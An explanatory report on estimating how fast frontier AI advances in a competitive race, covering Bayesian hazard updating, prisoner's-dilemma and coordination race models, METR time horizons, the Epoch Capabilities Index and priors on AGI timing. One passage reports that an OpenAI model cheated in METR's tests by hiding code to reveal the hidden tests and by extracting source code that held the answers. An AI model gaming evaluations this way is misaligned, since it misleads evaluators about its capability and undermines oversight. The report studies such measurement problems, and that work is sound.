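# How fast frontier AI could advance in a competitive race: Bayesian and game-theoretic estimates

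## What does it take to estimate the speed of an AI race?

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given date. A handful of companies develop it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete to build stronger systems first. To estimate how fast this race will go, forecasters need a capability track, a numeric scale for recording how capable each developer's systems are over time. The frontier is the highest value any developer has reached by a given date, and the speed of the race is how fast the frontier rises.

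The speed of an AI race depends on two things that nobody knows well. One is the technology, meaning how much capability a given amount of effort produces and how hard the next step is. The other is the effort itself, meaning the computing power ("compute"), money and researchers' time that each developer puts into stronger models. Each developer chooses its effort based partly on what it thinks its rivals are doing.

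*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers going through the takeoff period, which runs from full automation of coding at an AI company to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The developers take 18 months if they race. With the same technology, they take 69 months under a common rule that sets one level of research for all of them and maximises their joint payoff. A forecaster who knew everything about the technology but nothing about how much effort the developers would choose could therefore be off by a factor of almost four. The 18 months is itself an assumption. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing developers would choose the effort assumed to go with it.

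The growth measured in recent years reflects the effort developers made at the time. If they later push harder or agree to slow down, extrapolating that growth will no longer be a good guide to future progress, even if the technology responds to effort just as before.

### Learning from a breakthrough that has not come

Forecasters often describe the timing of an uncertain event by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If the total over some period is H, the chance that the event happens within the period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12. The chance is about 11%, slightly less than 12%, because the later months count only if the event did not happen in the earlier ones. The arithmetic is the same for research breakthroughs and catastrophes, and race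 models use hazard rates for both, so it helps to check which event a given hazard refers to.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The forecaster then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

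Suppose that the next breakthrough is either easy, with a hazard of 0.4 a year, or hard, with a hazard of 0.1, and that a forecaster gives the two even odds. A year passes and nothing happens. An easy breakthrough would fail to arrive in that time with probability e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and a hard one with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.90. The posterior probability of "easy" is therefore

0.5 × 0.67 / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.43.

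One year without a breakthrough is weak evidence, lowering the forecaster's probability that the higher hazard applies from 50% to 43%. A second such year lowers it to 35%, and after five it is 18%. The hazard under each hypothesis stays the same, but the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year falls from 21% at the start to about 14% after five years because the forecaster gives more weight to the lower hazard.

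This assumes that developers were trying as hard as the forecaster thought. If the hazard is proportional to effort and they in fact worked at half strength, the hazards for the year were 0.2 for an easy breakthrough and 0.05 for a hard one, and the same year without a breakthrough lowers the probability of "easy" only to 46%. An easy breakthrough pursued at half effort and a hard one pursued at double effort both have a hazard of 0.2 a year, so an outsider who sees only the dates of breakthroughs cannot tell them apart, and their forecast will be wrong as soon as the effort changes.

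How hard a developer pushes depends in turn on which hazard it believes its rival faces. A developer would put the chance of being beaten within the year at 33% under the easy hazard and just under 10% under the hard one, so its effort would probably differ between the two cases.

### Two developers who race or pause

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about sitting together. Once both are in the same shop, neither wants to leave alone. Meeting at either shop is therefore an equilibrium, and the concept gives no reason to expect one over the other.

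*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives one payoff formula for AI races that yields two quite different games. It models two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The formula works just as well for two companies. Here, "pause" means the baseline pace and "race" means the accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one pauses, it comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, both lose c because of the added danger.

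Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Two developers who both pause expect 6 each, and two who both race expect 6 − c. One that pauses while the other races expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − c, which is 4 − c, and its racing rival expects 8 − c. With a small cost of danger, c = 1, the payoffs are these, developer 1's first:

| | Developer 2 pauses | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 pauses** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
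| **Developer 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Developer 1 does better by racing if its rival pauses (7 against 6), and also if its rival races (5 against 3). The same goes for developer 2. So both race and get 5, when both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now raise the cost of danger to c = 3 and leave everything else alone:

| | Developer 2 pauses | Developer 2 races |
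|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival pauses, racing now brings 5 and pausing brings 6, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, since pausing alone brings only 1. This is a coordination game, and like the friends in the coffee shop, the two developers can end up at either equilibrium. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing past a rival that holds back, and a coordination game when c is larger. With these numbers, that gain is 2.

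Nobody has measured such payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar matrix to set out the case for racing, which it then argues against, and warns that little beyond the order of the payoffs deserves any weight. The formula also assumes that both developers bear c in full as soon as one of them races, so a developer facing a racing rival cannot escape the danger by holding back, and racing is always its better reply. The outcome can differ when each side sets its own level of safety. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, model two states of unequal strength in this way and find two further outcomes. If loss of control over the AI looks harmful enough, both states pause without needing any assurance about the other. In other cases the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

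Neither table includes a date. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. They also give a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round, but the chance of arrival per round is the same whether or not the countries race. Racing in this model changes who is first and how dangerous the result is, but not how soon AGI is likely to arrive.

### When developers are unsure of each other

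In the tables, each developer knows the other's payoffs, but real developers have to guess them. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their analysis. Suppose a developer with the payoffs of the coordination game thinks its rival will pause with probability q. Pausing is worth 6q + 1(1 − q) and racing is worth 5q + 3(1 − q), so pausing is better only if q is above two thirds. This threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of q makes pausing better.

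Now suppose the rival is either careless or careful. A careless rival has c = 1 and races regardless, while a careful one has c = 3 and is currently willing to pause. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival is careful, which is high enough for the developer to pause too. Then it learns that the rival has ordered an enormous number of chips, which a careless rival is three times as likely to do as a careful one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the rival is careful fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. That is below the two-thirds threshold for pausing, so the developer races, even though the technology hasn't changed and the rival may have had an innocent reason for buying the chips.

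The factor of three is the weak point in this example because it depends on what each kind of rival would choose to do. A careless rival who knew that others were watching its chip orders might buy chips less openly. Because strategies and beliefs depend on each other, an analyst has to solve for both together.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player makes its best choice whenever it has to act, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must follow from everyone's strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

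The lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* state the definition in this two-part form, and the standard paper on the concept is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (1991). The proviso "wherever the rule applies" matters because if a rival does something that no kind of rival would do in the equilibrium, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. In that case, the definition allows a wide range of beliefs, and different beliefs can support different equilibria.

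### Pushing, stopping and cutting corners

Race models in the literature cover three different questions: how hard developers push, how far they go before they stop, and how much safety they give up to win. Only the first bears directly on calendar speed, but people cite all of these models as if they were about how fast AI will arrive.

In Gan's model, each developer picks a research share, the fraction of its compute that it spends on making more capable models, and the model derives an arrival date from that choice. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1, rather than doubling it. This is because the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, and installed compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer reaches the later stages with far more compute. For the same reason, the common rule has to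 cut the research share to 0.06% to stretch the takeoff period to 69 months.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at each moment a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety advances at a constant rate between those two speeds. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the hazard of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. In a middle range of hazard, if both firms start level with safety, racing and advancing together at the pace of safety are both equilibria. If safety moves at half of top speed, the frontier rises twice as fast in the racing equilibrium as in the other, with the same technology and payoffs. Top speed is 1 by definition, so a forecaster needs a number from outside the model to convert it into capability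 gained per year.

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models when firms stop. Both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good, so the only unknown is the capability level at which they stop. At each moment, a firm compares the percentage rate at which continuing would raise its later profits with the hazard rate of disaster. When the hazard is low relative to the gain in profits, the firm continues whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, a preference that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both expressed in January 2026. The result determines the level at which capability growth ends, but not how fast capability grows until then.

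*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of these models, which is about safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its level of precautions is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. In the simplest version, teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and every team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the Nash equilibrium level of precautions is one half with two teams and one fifth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Skimping on safety improves a team's odds of winning, but it does not make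 the race end sooner, because the model does not include time.

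## How fast is measured capability growing, and how certain are the numbers?

Two measures of AI capability are widely used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. Both measures show frontier capability rising quickly. By METR's figures, the time horizon has doubled every 89 days or every six and a half months, depending on the year the trend line starts, and the two rates lead to very different forecasts.

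### From human working times to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.

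Next, an AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools and with software that lets it work through many steps, attempts each task several times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Agents usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, and METR fits a smooth curve to the decline. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

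where t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most likely, and it reduces the weight of each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

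Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures for it imply a slope of roughly 0.6. Take a task of three hours. The difference ln 12 − ln 3 is 1.39, which times 0.6 gives 0.83, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.83)) is 0.70. The model should therefore pass about 70% of the time. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours.

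A model with a 50% chance of completing a twelve-hour task has an 80% chance only on tasks that take little more than an hour. The curve also gives a 30% chance on a 48-hour task, but no data support that figure because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks that a model always passes with tasks that it always fails. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it checked the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026), a January note by one of the measure's main authors, complains that the horizon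 is misread as the time an agent can work alone and says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

METR estimates part of the uncertainty by resampling its data. It draws task families at random, with repetition, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. The spread of horizons over many draws gives the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

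### One score from many benchmarks

Benchmarks wear out. A test that separates two weak models is too easy for two strong ones, and a test that separates strong models gives all the weak ones zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which joins up tests of different difficulty. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

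expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The steeper the slope, the narrower the range of abilities over which scores climb from near zero to near 100%.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark X, a new model scores 73% on a harder benchmark Y, and nobody has tested both models on the same benchmark. A third model, tested on both benchmarks, scores 88% on X and 27% on Y. Let both benchmarks have a slope of 2. The old model's ability then equals the difficulty of X. The third model's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of X and half a unit below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 1.5 units harder than X. The new model's ability is half a unit above the difficulty of Y, so it is 2 units more able than the old model.

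In the real calculation, nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the abilities and difficulties, choosing the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, multiplying every ability and difficulty by a constant and dividing every slope by it leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The published ECI uses the same approach with larger numbers.

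The method reduces each model's ability to one number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Their fit underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimates several Claude models on a test that involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on images. Because developers specialise, a developer can gain on the index by improving at whatever the benchmarks happen to cover. Ho and colleagues also think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all scores on them are still close to zero.

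### Growth rates and the periods they come from

In its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time of the frontier's 50% time horizon, using data up to late 2025.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
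| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. It did not retest the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new suite's trend line starting in 2019 uses their old scores.

The doubling time gets shorter down each column, which could mean that progress sped up. But it also gets shorter across the lower two rows, where only the tests and, to some extent, the selection of models differ. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but that the new suite is still better.

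Other estimates since then put the doubling time at about four months. METR's January note on limitations reports that horizons rose about sixfold over nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, gave a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before that month's update. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth outside software, with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months.

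On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the frontier gained an average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), but the pace changed over time. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they list from June 2024, scored 1.81, a gain of about 0.17 a year. GPT-5 then scored 2.65 in August 2025, a gain of about 0.72 a year. These rates are rough because each compares only two models, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the first period would have predicted only about a quarter of the progress in the second.

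The latest figures on the published scale are from autumn 2026. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

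The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company. According to the assessment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

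METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as roughly a doubling of the pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. It also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

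### Straight lines and exponential curves

People describe the ECI as rising in a straight line and the time horizon as growing exponentially. These descriptions are compatible and don't imply different views on whether progress is speeding up, because the two formulas have the same form. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon where the ECI uses ability, and the logarithm of the task's length where the ECI uses difficulty. If ability rises by a fixed amount each year, so does the logarithm of the horizon, which means the horizon itself is multiplied by a fixed factor each year.

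Ho and colleagues checked this against METR's original data. They fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that both datasets cover and tested it on the rest. The correlation was high (R² = 0.85), and the resulting conversion is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

It gives time horizons of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, not far from the 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours that METR measured directly on the new suite. A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6. The horizon would therefore double about every four months, although the main text of the paper says around five.

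How large an acceleration looks depends heavily on the scale. Suppose a developer's ability score starts to gain 1.9 times as many points a year. If the developer's horizon had been growing eightfold a year, the same change would make it grow 8^1.9-fold, or about 52-fold, a year. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much more useful the models will be.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. On this curve, difficulty barely changes for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5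 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the next year. If Fithian is right, some of the very fast growth in the trend line that starts in 2024 may come from models moving through the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

### How much a single horizon can move

In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its own fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve a little too shallow. When a model is strong, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so removing the penalty in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models changed less. The correction has little effect on the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and spread over the nearly two years of data since 2024, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to around 93 days.

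Occasional failures on easy tasks distort the curve in a similar way. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so fitting it to a model that sometimes fails them flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The resulting curve was steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

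Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its contractors fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' guesses fall within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest partly because their recorded times are too high, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It stresses that this extrapolation is uncertain.

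The table gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under several of these choices.

| What METR changed | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (after the March correction) | 11 h 59 min |
| Counted every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Left out the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Left out public tasks and adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

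Opus 4.6's result falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Nearly all the difference comes from the five AI research tasks that METR's suite includes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them, with success rising from 0% to 100% on one. A developer could train on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Because removing so few tasks can lower the result by almost five hours, a gap of an hour or two between two models is weak evidence of which is more capable.

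Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon, but at least one reasonable change raises it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong forum post with mostly AI-written code, finds that horizons rise by 28% to 47% when the analysis includes people who tried a task and failed, because using only successful times makes tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower all horizons by a factor of 2.3.

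The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of these variations. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 means that models reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later than the published line indicates. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects such an error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

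The software used to run a model also affects its measured horizon. In January METR moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, and ran five models on both with the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on Vivaria to 6.0 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences lie within the confidence intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria when METR compared results task by task. The effect nearly disappeared for the three models METR ran on both platforms with the new task suite.

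The most extreme case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because few long tasks remain. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours.

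The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours depends on one scoring rule, and it equals a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far beyond its competitors. That inference is sensible, but it relies partly on the trend, so forecasters should not use it as independent evidence that the trend continued.

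### The ceiling of the tests, and real work

These problems get worse as models approach the upper end of the suite. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, the results give almost no basis for telling a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. The benchmarks in the ECI have ceilings too, but Epoch AI can add harder ones, as long as enough models take both the old and the new tests.

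METR responded in November with a revised evaluation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on capabilities that matter for AI research, which they also describe in the title as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

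This is a problem for both tracks, because tests that a program can mark tend to contain the kind of work that developers can most easily train their models to do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, works well in coding and mathematics and less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear. If progress is faster on checkable tasks than on others, both the time horizon and the ECI overstate the general pace, even if they agree closely with each other.

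Records of real work offer a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents at the company complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates ranged by kind of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

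These figures allow a crude calculation with METR's formula. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. These horizons are much shorter than those METR measured for the best models on its own tasks, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, but the exact values mean little because they are far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported.

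The contrast fits a criticism of METR by the writer Ramez Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He has a good case that real-world capability is lower, but his case that it is growing more slowly seems weaker, since it rests on a few months at one company and applies more clearly to high reliability than to a 50% success rate. Still, someone who wants to know when AI will do a job without supervision probably cares more about 80% than 50%.

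METR would accept much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### One year ahead

A one-year projection can start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and apply the doubling times estimated from METR's data.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 12 hours becomes | In 40-hour working weeks |
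|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours | 5 |
| Four months | 8-fold | 96 hours | 2.4 |
| Seven months | 3.3-fold | 39 hours | 1 |

All three results are well above the 16 hours up to which METR trusted the suite that produced the starting value.

The estimates in this table vary because they use different data windows, and this variation is larger than the statistical error within a window. For the trend since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. That interval corresponds to growth of between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold a year, a factor of 2.2. Starting the trend in 2019 instead gives 3.6-fold growth a year, and starting it in 2024 gives 17-fold, a factor of nearly 5. Over two years, these gaps compound to a factor of about 5 for the statistical error and more than 20 for the choice of window. An error in the starting horizon does not compound.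 If the true value is 6 hours rather than 12, every later value is half as large.

Statistics alone can't settle which window to use. A long window includes more models but assumes that the same process has been at work since GPT-2. A short one would reveal a real change of pace sooner, but it rests on few models, and METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure. A forecaster looking for the latest change may also mistake a run of good releases for a new trend. Four months is a reasonable middle value because it roughly matches both METR's line since 2023 and the conversion from the ECI. These two estimates are not fully independent, since Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to make the conversion.

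Extrapolating the trend also requires an assumption about its shape. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown so far, and with data from only the rising part of such a curve, tiny differences would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but one may still exist.

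These doubling times come from years in which developers were competing and spending more and more on compute, so they could change if those conditions do. Ho and colleagues note that their extrapolation leaves out whatever drives the trend. Those drivers can shift. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent change at Anthropic. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress there in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

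## What evidence can justify a date for a breakthrough?

A breakthrough would change trends like METR's, so forecasters need other evidence to estimate when one will happen. They use "breakthrough" for both a new method that speeds up AI progress and the arrival of a milestone such as AGI. Most published dates are for AGI.

### Years without success

The earlier example of an easy and a hard breakthrough allowed only two hazard rates. Forecasters seldom have a reason to pick exactly two, so they can spread their belief over all possible hazards with a gamma distribution. It has two settings, a shape a and a "rate" b, which in this case is a number of years. The average hazard is a/b a year, and

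chance of success within t years = 1 − (b / (b + t))^a.

With a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 years, the average hazard is 0.1 a year, and the chance of success within five years is 1 − 10/15, or 33%. Each year without success adds 1 to the rate, and each success adds 1 to the shape. After five years without success, the rate is 15 and the chance of success in the next five years is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. The median wait, the time within which success is as likely as not, has grown from 10 years to 15.

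The oldest rule of this kind is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to ask how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Counting each year since AI research began as a field at Dartmouth in 1956 as a failed trial gives 64 failures by 2020, which implies a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

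Davidson does not believe this number because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of AGI within a decade. If a trial is a month instead of a year, that becomes 99%. With his "semi-informative" priors, the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability instead. He prefers values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, with a central value of 1 in 300, partly because 11 ambitious research efforts that he lists took a median of 75 years. Starting from 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

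These rules are closely related to the gamma example. Laplace's rule gives the same results over whole years as a gamma prior with shape 1 and a rate of 1 year, and Davidson's central case matches a rate of 299 years. Sixty-four years without success raise the first rate from 1 to 65 but the second only from 299 to 363. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Anyone who gives AGI a very low probability of being built soon must have expected, before the research began, that it would take centuries.

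### When to start counting, and what to count

Suppose the researchers in the gamma example began five years earlier than the forecaster thought. They have then gone ten years without success, so the rate is 20 and the chance of success in the next five years falls from 25% to 20%. The start date matters most when the prior is optimistic. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the same change raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

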